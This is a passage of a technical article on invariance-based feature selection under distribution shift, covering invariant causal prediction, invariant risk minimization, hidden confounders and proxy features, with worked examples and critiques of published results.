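# Invariance-based feature selection under distribution shift when its causal assumptions fail

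## What invariance-based feature selection is and what it promises

Invariance-based feature selection is a family of statistical methods for choosing the inputs of a predictive model that will have to work on data unlike its training data. An analyst takes records from several sources, such as hospitals, and keeps only the input features whose relationship to the target (the quantity to predict) is the same in all of them. The hope is that these relationships will also hold in a new hospital. The methods come from research on causal inference, and the theorems behind them rest on causal assumptions that are hard to check and that real data often violate.

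### Environments, shifts and causes

An environment, also called a domain, is a setting whose data follow one distribution, such as a hospital, a state, or an experimental condition. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives ten countries and consecutive blocks of time in economic data as examples. He distinguishes the environments in the training data from the much larger set that the model may later be applied to, which in the first example is every other country in the world.

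Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the features changes. For example, a new hospital may have older patients, but a patient with a given age, smoking history and cough has the same chance of disease there as anywhere else. Under concept shift, the chance of disease given those same features changes.

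The kind of shift an analyst faces depends partly on which features she picks. Suppose staff at the new hospital record a cough far more readily than staff elsewhere. A model that uses the cough then suffers concept shift, while a model that uses only age and smoking is unaffected. Invariance-based feature selection exploits this dependence. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) describe their approach in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* as a relaxation of covariate shift, which they assume for some subset of the features rather than all of them.

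Researchers use a structural causal model to reason about which features might belong to that subset. The model has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes plus random noise. In the disease example, smoking and age enter the equation for the disease, so they are the causal parents of the target. The disease enters the equation for the cough, so the cough is a child of the target (an anti-causal feature). An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others alone, as when a city bans smoking or a clinic hands out cough medicine. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both the features and the target. Poverty could be one if nobody recorded it.

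Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, work through a small case that fits the disease story, although they attach no story to it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose $X_1$ is a risk factor, $Y$ is the severity of the disease, $X_2$ is a symptom score, and $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. A least-squares regression on the risk factor alone has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression on both features puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the risk factor and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the symptom, so both weights depend on the environment. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the symptom's weight is 0.91. In a population with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the best weight would be 0.09, so a model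 fitted in the first population would give the symptom ten times too much weight in the second.

### The invariance condition

Write $E$ for the label of the environment and $X_S$ for the features in a chosen set $S$. The set is invariant if

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S,$$

that is, if the target is independent of the environment given the selected features. Someone who already knows a patient's values for those features learns nothing more about the disease by finding out which hospital the patient came from.

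Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, state the condition in this form and require that $E$ be neither a direct cause of the target nor one of its effects. Their example is the fertility rate of a country in a given year. They consider nine candidate predictors, including infant mortality and GDP per capita, and use the continent as the environment. The continent qualifies only if it affects fertility solely through the other variables. They call that choice debatable, and a custom or religion that differs between continents could violate the requirement by affecting fertility in other ways.

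The causal parents satisfy the condition because of the target's structural equation, $Y = f(X_{\mathrm{pa}}, \varepsilon)$, where $X_{\mathrm{pa}}$ are the parents and $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of them. For fixed values of the parents, the distribution of $Y$ depends only on the function $f$ and the distribution of the noise. If no environment alters either of these, the distribution of $Y$ given its parents is the same in all environments, however much the parents vary. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and dates the observation to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

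The argument requires the target's mechanism to be unchanged and the noise to be independent of the parents, which a hidden confounder would generally prevent. The set of parents must also be complete. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that a set that omits some direct causes, or replaces them with indirect ones, may fail. If the analyst leaves out smoking and one hospital has many more smokers, disease rates among patients of the same age will differ between hospitals.

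Peters and his co-authors tested the condition on real data by comparing ordinary yeast cells with cells in which experimenters had deleted some gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more among the altered cells, so the empty feature set was not invariant for it. The difference between the two groups was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W.

That result does not show that YPL273W is a cause, because sets other than the parents can also be invariant. If the disease is equally common and equally severe everywhere, the empty set passes the invariance test, though a model with no features predicts poorly. If doctors in all the training hospitals record coughs the same way, age, smoking and cough together also pass. When the environments are identical, every set passes.

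Invariance across the training domains also doesn't guarantee invariance in a new domain. Rojas-Carulla et al. distinguish the assumption that a set of features is invariant across the training domains, which is testable, from the assumption that this invariance extends to the new domain, which is testable only with labelled data from that domain. They believe that no nontrivial statement about an unseen domain is possible without an assumption of the second kind.

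### The worst-case guarantee

The worst-case error of a predictor is its largest expected error over a stated class of possible environments. For a linear model with coefficients $b$, squared error and a class $\mathcal{F}$, the analyst looks for the solution of

$$\min_b \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\big].$$

Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains every environment that leaves the target's mechanism unchanged, including those that shift the features arbitrarily far. The field's central promise is that the solution is then the vector of causal coefficients, with zeros for every feature that is not a parent of the target.

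Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof that also covers nonlinear models. Let $f_c$ be the true function in the target's equation, with noise added to it, and let $f$ be any rival predictor. Now let an intervention set all the features to chosen values $a$. The noise in the target is independent of features that somebody set by hand, so the expected squared error of the rival is

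$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \big(f_c(a) - f(a)\big)^2.$$

The causal function has an error of exactly $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ at every $a$. Any other function has a larger error wherever it differs from the causal one, and an adversary can pick such an $a$. For linear models the gap grows without limit as $a$ moves outward, so any other coefficients have an infinite worst-case error. The symptom doesn't help here because forcing it to a value cuts its link with the disease.

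Rojas-Carulla and his co-authors proved a version that does not involve causes. If the relationship between a set of features and the target carries over to the test domain, the best predictor from that set minimises the worst-case error over all test distributions that preserve the relationship. On this account, robustness depends on the invariance persisting, and causal knowledge is a reason to expect that it will.

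The guarantee depends heavily on interventions being able to move the features arbitrarily far. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, a 2020 paper on minimax prediction, the condition for linear models is that interventions create unbounded variability in every direction of the features. Differences between hospitals rarely meet this condition.

Under milder shifts, the guarantee does not imply a low error, or even a lower error than ordinary regression on all the features. In the three-variable example, with $\sigma^2$ still at 10, the risk factor alone predicts the disease with a mean squared error of 10, and the two features together with an error of 0.91. If a new clinic scores every symptom too high by 3, the error of the two-feature model rises to about 8.3, which is still better than 10. The two models have equal errors at an offset of about 3.3, more than three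 times the standard deviation of the symptom's own noise. At an offset of 10, the two-feature model has an error of almost 84, while the risk-factor model stays at 10. Dropping the symptom therefore protects against large changes but makes the error without a shift eleven times as large, so whether an analyst should drop it depends on how large the changes will be.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) make the same criticism in general terms in *Causality-oriented robustness*. They describe a causal model as a conservative choice, with "subpar predictive performance on moderately perturbed data". Rojas-Carulla and his co-authors studied average error instead of worst-case error, in a model where the target's effect on its child varies randomly between domains. If the effects have a mean of zero, a pooled regression on all features never has a lower average error than a regression on the invariant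 set. Otherwise, their proof establishes an advantage for the invariant set only when the effects vary enough between domains, and pooling can do better when they vary little.

Researchers now distinguish methods by the size of the shift they consider. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) separates infinite-robustness methods, whose analysis does not account for bounded shifts, from finite-robustness methods, whose analysis does. Anchor regression, which penalises errors that vary with the environment, is a finite-robustness method.

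### Finding causes and predicting well

Invariance-based feature selection can be used to find the causes of a disease or to predict the disease in a new hospital. A method that is good at one can be poor at the other.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP) as a method for finding causes. It tests feature sets for invariance and keeps only the features common to all the sets that pass. If the assumptions hold and the tests have an error rate of 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every feature in the result is a true parent. The guarantee does not cover true parents that ICP leaves out. Bühlmann reports that on yeast data with 6,170 genes, ICP returned eight significant cause-and-effect pairs, six of which were confirmed strong effects. That list could be very useful to a biologist deciding which experiment to run next, but it would provide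 few inputs for prediction.

Rojas-Carulla et al. designed their procedure for prediction. Like ICP, it tests feature sets for invariance, but it then picks the passing set with the smallest error on validation data. In their example with identical training domains, this method selects every feature, whereas ICP returns none because it keeps only the features shared by all passing sets, and the empty set passes. They write that ICP "performs very badly" when used for transfer.

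The predictive rule has a drawback too. In the earlier example, doctors at all the hospitals record coughs in the same way, but patients differ in age and smoking. With enough data to reject the sets that fail, ICP leaves the cough out, because age and smoking pass without it. The predictive rule keeps the cough, because it lowers the error and the training data gives no reason to exclude it. If the next hospital records coughs differently, that model has no protection. The rule gets its lower error by assuming that mechanisms that were stable in training will stay stable, including ones other than the target's own, such as how doctors record coughs.

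Later work addresses which invariant set a forecaster should use. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a counterexample in which the full set of stable features is not the most robust choice, and proposes estimating the worst-case error of each subset and choosing the subset with the lowest. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) identifies, under stated conditions, the largest set of features for which the conditional mean of the outcome stays the same in a new environment when interventions affect only a specified group of features. In both papers, the purpose of finding causes is to reduce error in the new environment.

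### From ICP to learned representations

Haavelmo had observed that causal relationships imply invariance, and Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used invariance to infer causes, in a paper that circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2016. Their main results concerned linear models, and Heinze-Deml and her co-authors extended the tests to nonlinear ones. Rojas-Carulla and his co-authors also released their transfer method as a preprint in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2018.

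Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky et al. proposed in 2019, learns a representation instead of selecting features. A representation is a function that turns the raw input into new features, and IRM seeks one for which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. The motivating example was image classification. A classifier trained on cows in green pasture and camels on sand may learn to recognise the landscape, and it will then fail on a cow at the beach. Searching over subsets of pixels makes little sense here because no single pixel is a cause, and the search would also be computationally infeasible because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

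For squared error, this is weaker than the invariance condition above, because only the mean of the target given the representation has to agree across environments, not its whole distribution. Arjovsky and his co-authors consider this an advantage of IRM. In their three-variable example, the noise in the target differs between environments, so ICP, which compares the full distribution of the errors, would reject even the true parent. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) later returned to the stricter condition for learned features, treating time as a continuous environment.

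IRM prompted much follow-up work, some of it critical. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM prefers an invariant predictor that generalises worse to new environments. A forecaster who uses learned representations must therefore still choose among several invariances, and it is harder to see which causal assumption the method relies on.

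Doctors can at least check a feature list against what they know about the disease. But the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold in full for the analyst and her hospitals. The new hospital may treat the disease differently, one of the disease's causes may be unmeasured, and the shift will be finite. She then needs to know how much of the worst-case guarantee still holds, and whether that justifies the predictive features she gave up.

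## Which assumption fails, and what each failure costs in prediction error

The guarantee that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error depends on four assumptions. Each serves a different purpose, and an analyst who can guess which one will fail can also estimate roughly how much the failure will increase prediction error.

- The target's mechanism stays the same. If it does, the coefficients from the training hospitals are still correct in the new one.
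- The analyst has measured all the parents, and no hidden confounder shifts. Otherwise the relationship between the measured features and the target can change even though the mechanism has not.
- The shift acts on the features and is strong. A weak shift does too little damage to the non-causal features to justify dropping them.
- The model has the right form. The right features with the wrong function can still give bad predictions once those features leave the range of the training data.

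### A parent, a target and a child

A version of the earlier disease example is small enough to calculate every error by hand. The risk factor $X_1$ has variance 1, and

$$Y = bX_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = sY + \eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noises with variance 1. The number $b$ is the effect of the risk factor on the disease, and $s$ is the effect of the disease on the symptom score. Both equal 1 in the training data, and either may differ in the new hospital.

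A regression on the risk factor alone gives the causal predictor, $X_1$. A regression on both features can also use the difference $X_2 - X_1$, which equals $\varepsilon + \eta$ in the training data. The two noises have the same variance, so the best estimate of $\varepsilon$ is half of that difference. Adding it to $X_1$ gives the pooled predictor, $(X_1 + X_2)/2$.

In a new hospital the causal predictor misses the target by $Y - X_1 = (b-1)X_1 + \varepsilon$. Its mean squared error is therefore

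$$1 + (b-1)^2.$$

For the pooled predictor, substituting the equations for $X_2$ and $Y$ gives

$$Y - \tfrac{1}{2}(X_1+X_2) = \Big(b\big(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\big)-\tfrac12\Big)X_1 + \big(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\big)\varepsilon - \tfrac12\eta,$$

and, because the three terms are independent, an error of

$$\Big(b\big(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\big)-\tfrac12\Big)^2 + \big(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\big)^2 + \tfrac14.$$

With $b = s = 1$, the causal predictor has an error of 1 and the pooled predictor has an error of 0.5, so leaving out the symptom doubles the error if the distribution does not shift.

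| Change in the new hospital | Causal predictor | Pooled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the risk factor rises tenfold | 1 | 0.5 |
| Symptom no longer responds to the disease ($s = 0$) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Symptom responds in reverse ($s = -1$) | 1 | 3.5 |
| Risk factor no longer causes the disease ($b = 0$) | 2 | 0.75 |
| $b = 0$ and $s = 0$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| $b = 0$ and $s = -1$ | 2 | 2.75 |

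The theory is meant for cases like the rows in which only $s$ changes, but even there the causal predictor does better only when the change is large. Setting the pooled error equal to 1 at $b = 1$ gives $s^2 - 3s + 1 = 0$, with solutions of about 0.38 and 2.62. The causal predictor has the lower error only when $s$ is outside this range, which means that the symptom's response to the disease must fall by more than 60% or rise to more than 2.6 times its old size. At $s = 1.5$ the pooled error is 0.375, lower than in training, because the symptom has become a more sensitive sign of the disease.

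Measurement noise would have to increase just as drastically to push the pooled error above 1. If the variance of $\eta$ rises from 1 to $\tau^2$ and nothing else changes, the pooled error is $(1+\tau^2)/4$, so the variance must more than triple. An analyst who expects moderate changes can compromise by putting only a quarter of the predictor's weight on the symptom, which gives an error of 0.625 in training and 1.125 at $s = 0$.

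The second row is a pure covariate shift. Patients in the new hospital have far more varied risk factors, but neither predictor gets any worse. Whether to drop the symptom therefore depends on whether its link to the disease has changed, not on how different the new population looks.

Now suppose that a new treatment stops the risk factor from causing the disease, so that $b = 0$ while $s$ is still 1. The causal predictor goes on treating the risk factor as dangerous, and its error rises to 2. The pooled error rises only to 0.75. For any $b$, as long as $s = 1$, the pooled error is

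$$0.5 + \tfrac14 (b-1)^2,$$

so a change in the effect of the risk factor adds a quarter of what it adds to the error of the causal predictor. The symptom follows the disease however the disease came about. Patients whom the risk factor no longer makes ill have milder symptoms, and their low scores pull the pooled prediction down. The same factor of a quarter applies if the disease becomes more severe for everyone by a constant amount.

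A stable child of the target thus reduces the error caused by a change in the causal mechanism. Dropping it removes the analyst's exposure to changes in the symptom but increases her exposure to changes in the disease. In the last two rows of the table, the pooled predictor has the lower error even when both links are cut and the symptom score is pure noise, because it gives the useless risk factor only half the weight that the causal predictor does. The causal predictor has the lower error again only when the symptom is actively misleading.

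### The right features in the wrong function

The causal predictor can also fail with every causal assumption intact. Suppose the effect of the risk factor is slightly curved:

$$Y = X_1 + 0.2\,(X_1^2 - 1) + \varepsilon,$$

with $X_1$ normally distributed. A straight line fitted to the training data still comes out as $X_1$, and its error is 1.08 instead of 1. Few analysts would notice. In a new hospital where the risk factor is on average 3 standard deviations higher, the curve has pulled far away from the line, and the error is 5.76.

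A linear regression on both features has the same fault, but the symptom again compensates for much of it. The pooled error rises from 0.52 in training to 1.60 in the new hospital. A more flexible model would fit the curve within the range of the training data, but almost nothing would constrain its predictions beyond that range, where the worst-case guarantee was supposed to be useful.

### When the features are effects of the target

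In a diagnosis, the most useful features are usually effects of the disease. A shift may then change how common the disease is, which also changes the probability of disease given each symptom. Suppose 90% of patients with a disease have a certain sign, as do 10% of patients without it. A patient with the sign has a 90% chance of being ill in a clinic where half the patients are ill, but only a 50% chance in a clinic where one in ten is. The disease produces the sign in the same way in both clinics, but the target's distribution given the feature differs, so the feature fails the invariance condition.

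In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) asked which causal structures allow invariance. One of their examples is a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic damage. Its performance varied considerably across 11 clinics in Thailand, and possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Wang and Veitch treat these as nuisance factors, which affect the input but do not cause the target, and whose association with the target differs in strength between environments. Lighting, for example, would be associated with the target if nurses left the light on more often for patients who see badly.

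Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description, and the invariant quantity is different in each. If the features unaffected by the nuisance factors are the parents of the target, then the target's distribution given those features is stable, and selecting the parents is the right strategy. In the retina example, the features are effects of the disease, and their distribution given the disease is stable. The third family covers cases such as predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful, when cheerful people both write differently and judge more kindly. There, only the distribution of the unaffected features is stable. They conclude that a model that uses only the invariant part of the input may be robust or may have no guarantee, depending on the structure.

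An analyst who looks for features in retina data that satisfy $Y \perp E \mid X_S$ is therefore using a condition meant for a different causal structure. If the clinics differ in how common the disease is, she may discard damaged blood vessels as a feature, even though they are her best evidence of the disease.

### A shift in an unmeasured cause

The assumption about unmeasured variables is harder to assess than the others, because its failure can look like a change in the mechanism. Let $C$ be the measured parents of the target and $U$ the unmeasured ones. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, write the relationship that an analyst can observe in environment $e$ as

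$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\, P_e(U \mid C)\, dU.$$

The first factor inside the integral is the mechanism, which is the same everywhere. The second is the distribution of the unmeasured parent given the measured ones, which can differ between hospitals. If it does, the left-hand side differs too, as in the earlier example where the analyst leaves out smoking.

A hidden confounder makes matters worse because it also influences the features. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue in *When Shift Happens* (2025) that such confounders explain why benchmark results contradict theory. Ordinary models often do as well in new domains as methods built for robustness. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared feature sets on 16 prediction tasks and found that these models do better with all features than with the causal ones alone.

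Their starting point is that a shift in $U$ passes into everything downstream of it. The distribution of the features, for example, is

$$P(X) = \sum_U P(U)\, P(X \mid U),$$

so it changes when $P(U)$ does. If $U$ affects only the target, and the target causes the features, then the features' distribution given the target stays the same. If $U$ affects only the features, and they cause the target, then the target's distribution given the features stays the same, which is covariate shift. When $U$ affects both, neither stays the same. The frequency of the disease, the distribution of the features, and both conditional distributions can all change at once. One thing does remain stable, the joint distribution of features and target given $U$, but nobody has recorded $U$.

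### A relationship with the wrong sign

Reddy and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on a feature $X$ and a hidden confounder whose average differs in each environment. The outcome rises with $X$ within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave $X$ a negative slope. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. IRM and two other robustness methods, VREx and group DRO, made a similar mistake. VREx penalises differences in error between the training environments, and group DRO minimises the error in the worst of them.

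Three other regressions did better. The first also used summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, and recovered the right direction. The second used a feature related to the confounder, which further reduced the error in new environments. The third used the confounder itself and had the lowest possible error.

As an invented example, suppose $U$ is the wealth of a hospital's district. It is unrecorded, is the same for all the hospital's patients, and has mean 0 and variance 9 across hospitals. Alcohol consumption is $X = U + v$, and the severity of liver disease is $Y = X - 2U + \varepsilon$, where $v$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise terms, each with variance 1. In every hospital, one more unit of alcohol makes the disease one unit worse. But people in rich districts drink more and, for other reasons, have milder disease.

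Pooling all the hospitals gives a slope of $-0.8$, which has the wrong sign as an estimate of alcohol's effect but has a prediction error of only 4.6. The true causal slope of $+1$, used alone, has an error of 37 because it ignores wealth, which accounts for most of the difference between hospitals. The causal slope is therefore the right basis for advising a patient to drink less, even though it poorly predicts how ill the patients of an unfamiliar hospital are.

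Adding the hospital's average consumption as a feature solves the problem. With many patients, this average is very close to $U$, so a regression on $X$ and $\bar X$ gives $Y = X - 2\bar X + \varepsilon$, with an error of 1. The analyst can calculate the average in a new hospital without knowing who is ill. The method assumes that wealth affects drinking there as it did in training. If people in the new district drink more because of a local festival, the average will be a poor estimate of their wealth.

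### The decomposition of predictive information

Reddy and colleagues put the argument in general form with mutual information. $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and $I(A;B \mid C)$ is the same quantity among cases with the same value of $C$. Let $\phi$ be the features the model uses, either raw or after some transformation, and let $\hat Y$ be its prediction. The information that the prediction carries about the target is then

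$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y\mid E) - \tfrac12 I(\phi;E\mid Y) + \tfrac12 I(Y;E) + \tfrac12 I(\phi;E) - \tfrac12 I(Y;E\mid\phi) - I(\phi;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

| Term | Name | Meaning in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| $I(\phi;Y\mid E)$ | Conditional informativeness | What the features reveal about the disease among patients of one hospital |
| $I(\phi;E\mid Y)$ | Variation | How much the features differ between hospitals among equally ill patients |
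| $I(Y;E)$ | Label shift | How much the disease itself differs between hospitals |
| $I(\phi;E)$ | Feature shift | How much the features differ between hospitals |
| $I(Y;E\mid\phi)$ | Concept shift | What the name of the hospital adds about the disease once the features are known |
| $I(\phi;Y\mid\hat Y)$ | Residual | What the features reveal about the disease that the prediction fails to use |

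The formula follows from expanding $I(\phi;Y)$ in two ways, once through the features' dependence on the hospital and once through the target's, then averaging the results and subtracting the residual. It is an identity and assumes very little about causes. It is useful because many methods amount to changing one of its terms. IRM roughly corresponds to reducing variation, while other methods reduce feature shift by making the features look alike in all domains. Feature shift has a positive sign in the formula, so reducing it can make predictions less accurate.

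The main theorem concerns a confounder that affects both the features and the target. It covers two cases, one in which the features cause the target and one in which the target causes the features. According to the theorem, the four middle terms then cancel exactly and leave

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y\mid E) - I(\phi;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

Reddy and colleagues infer that a model should learn how the features predict the target within each environment, instead of one relationship that holds in all of them. They think this justifies mixtures of experts, which combine several specialised predictors. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, a 2025 paper on shifts in an unobserved confounder, proposes a mixture with one expert for each value of the confounder.

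### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover features that include both causes and effects of the target, such as the risk factor and the symptom in the example. Reddy and colleagues report that the features cause the target in 11 of 16 benchmark datasets, and that effects of the target are a small minority in the other five.

The proof has a more serious problem. When the features cause the target, it relies on two inequalities:

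$$I(\phi;E\mid Y) \ge I(\phi;E), \qquad I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E\mid\phi).$$

But the chain rule for mutual information implies that

$$I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E\mid Y) = I(Y;E) - I(Y;E\mid\phi)$$

for any three variables. The first inequality requires this common difference to be zero or negative, and the second requires it to be zero or positive. Both can hold only if it is exactly zero, which is the cancellation that the theorem claims. The authors read the inequalities off the causal graph, according to which paths conditioning opens or blocks. A graph can establish that two variables are independent, but in general it cannot settle which of two dependences is larger.

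The formula fails in a simple case with two hospitals of equal size, one in a rich district and one in a poor one. Everybody in the first drinks heavily and has the disease, and nobody in the second drinks heavily or has the disease. Over both hospitals together, drinking predicts the disease perfectly, so a prediction based on it carries one bit of information. Within each hospital, drinking does not vary, so it gives no information about the disease. The left side of the theorem's equation is therefore 1 and the right side is 0. A little randomness in drinking and disease would change these figures only slightly. The six-term identity still holds in this case, but the advice to concentrate on relationships within environments no longer follows from it without further assumptions.

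Predictive information also does not guarantee accuracy. Reddy and colleagues point out that if a classifier is always wrong about a yes-or-no question, its predictions carry the maximum information about the answer but have 0% accuracy. The theorem assumes that the environments are drawn from a single pool, whereas the analyst's new hospital has no label in her training data. A mixture of experts can work there only if the hospital's confounder takes values that at least one expert was trained on. Reddy and colleagues write that no finite set of observed features or proxies "can fully resolve the induced ambiguity".

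*When Shift Happens* appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The slides for the talk, titled *When Shifts Happen* and credited to Abbavaram Gowtham Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, present the same theorem with the same pairs of inequalities. The conference version's abstract still says that the authors "prove" the need for environment-specific relationships, but it no longer mentions proxies for hidden confounders and instead credits "non-causal but informative covariates".

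Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026) still use invariance when there is a hidden confounder. In *Boosted Control Functions*, they use a stronger notion of invariance that they designed for confounded models.

### Why features that are not causes can help

Reddy and colleagues call a feature informative if it is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of the target but still helps predict it, given the other features and the environment. The typical example is a proxy for the confounder. In the liver example, this could be the price of houses near the patient's address, which does not affect the liver but reflects the wealth of the district.

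Suppose the price equals $U$ plus noise with variance 1. Adding the price to the regression lowers the error from 4.6 to 2.9, and the coefficient of alcohol rises from $-0.8$ to slightly above zero. With a noise variance of 0.1, the error falls to 1.36 and the coefficient rises to 0.82, close to the true effect of 1. A better proxy brings the regression closer to comparing people in equally rich districts. Economists and epidemiologists adjust for measured confounders for the same reason.

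The authors state that, in the decomposition, informative features raise conditional informativeness and reduce concept shift. These features also increase feature shift and variation, and the increase in variation is a drawback. In simulations with a known confounder, the error fell as the number of proxies grew. The claim about concept shift is less secure than the simulations suggest, since the proof relies on the remark that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information. The proof also assumes that environments differ only through the confounder. That assumption would fail if one hospital took its house prices from an outdated register, and adding those prices could then increase concept shift.

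### Accuracies by feature set

To test the idea on real data, Reddy and colleagues used public benchmark datasets on outcomes such as income, food stamps and readmission to hospital. They took over an earlier division of the features into nested sets. The causal set holds features that clearly influence the target, the arguably causal set adds those that probably or possibly do, and the full set also includes features that do not, including some effects of the target. The average accuracies in the new domains, in per cent, were:

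| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strictly causal set came last for every method. It also did not make XGBoost more stable. XGBoost's shift gap (accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain) was $-11.3$ points with the causal features, $-8.1$ with the arguably causal features and $-8.2$ with all features.

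These figures are stronger evidence that a short list of causes can hurt accuracy than that proxies improve it. XGBoost gained 7.1 points between the smallest feature set and the largest, but 6.8 of those came from the arguably causal features, many of which may be parents that the strict list left out. The remaining features added 0.3 points for XGBoost and lowered the accuracy of the neural network, group DRO and VREx.

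The slides repeat the accuracies of the 2025 version. *[Paper Note] When Shift Happens*, an online summary of the conference version, gives lower ones for XGBoost: 64.35 with the causal set, 72.80 with the arguably causal set and 72.90 with all features. If those are the final figures, adding the features outside the arguably causal set raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

The low scores of IRM and VREx are weak evidence about invariance itself. The table averages each method over five random settings, and even after tuning on five of the datasets, IRM's optimisation failed too badly to test the principle. Its accuracy on income in the new domain was only 60.2% and identical across five random seeds, which suggests that the model gave everyone the same answer. On diabetes, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 32 points across seeds. XGBoost's lead may be partly due to the algorithm. *Boosting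 for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists reduced variance, better handling of missing variables and built-in feature selection among the usual explanations.

It is also uncertain whether hidden confounding caused the shifts in these datasets. Reddy and colleagues infer confounding because all the distributions they measured differ between domains. A change in a state's eligibility rules for food stamps could produce the same pattern by altering the mechanism directly. The measurements are also doubtful. For seven of the eight datasets, the estimated concept shift lies between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no outcome holds at most one bit of information. The estimates also violate the chain rule, which requires feature shift minus variation to equal label shift minus concept shift. For hospital readmission, the first difference is $-0.01$ and the second is $-1.96$.

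### When a proxy stops helping

A proxy is useful only as long as it tracks the variable it stands for. Zuo and Wang study this with an unmeasured parent $C_1$, a measured parent $C_2$ and a proxy $X$:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X.$$

All the variables on the right are independent with variance 1. In this population, the measured parent alone predicts the target with an error of 2, while the best predictor using both features, $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$, has an error of 1.5.

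If the average of the unmeasured parent then rises by $\delta$, the error is $2 + \delta^2$ for the causal predictor and $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ for the predictor with the proxy. At $\delta = 4$, the largest shift that Zuo and Wang simulated, the errors are 18 and 5.5. The proxy helps because it reflects the change in the unmeasured parent, as the symptom did for the disease. If instead the proxy picks up extra noise with variance $\delta^2$, the causal predictor's error stays at 2 and that of the predictor with the proxy rises to $1.5 + \delta^2/4$. The causal predictor has the lower error once $\delta$ exceeds about 1.4, and at $\delta = 4$ the errors are 2 and 5.5. In Zuo and Wang's simulations, too, the proxy lowered the error when its link to the unmeasured parent was stable and raised it when the proxy was strongly disturbed.

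Zuo and Wang therefore propose to choose the features separately for each new environment. Their algorithm applies a rule learned from the training environments to statistics of the new, unlabeled features, such as their variances and correlations, to determine whether to keep the proxy. Extra noise in the proxy would increase its variance and weaken its correlation with $C_2$. The method did better than fixed feature sets in simulations and in two applications, although the gains on census income data were small.

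Some shifts leave no such trace. Suppose the average of $X$ is 4 higher in the new environment and the features are otherwise unchanged. Dropping the proxy would raise the error from 5.5 to 18 if the unmeasured parent rose, but lower it to 2 if somebody recalibrated the instrument that measures $X$. The features have the same distribution either way, and Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of unlabelled features is enough in such cases. The analyst needs labels from the new environment, or somebody who knows whether the instrument was recalibrated.

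### A confounder already in the record

Sometimes the confounder is hidden only because the analyst left it out. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) discusses diagnosing a heart condition from an electrocardiogram (ECG). A high body mass index can cause left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and also changes the ECG directly. Many published models use the ECG alone, even though the patient's age, sex and body mass index are available.

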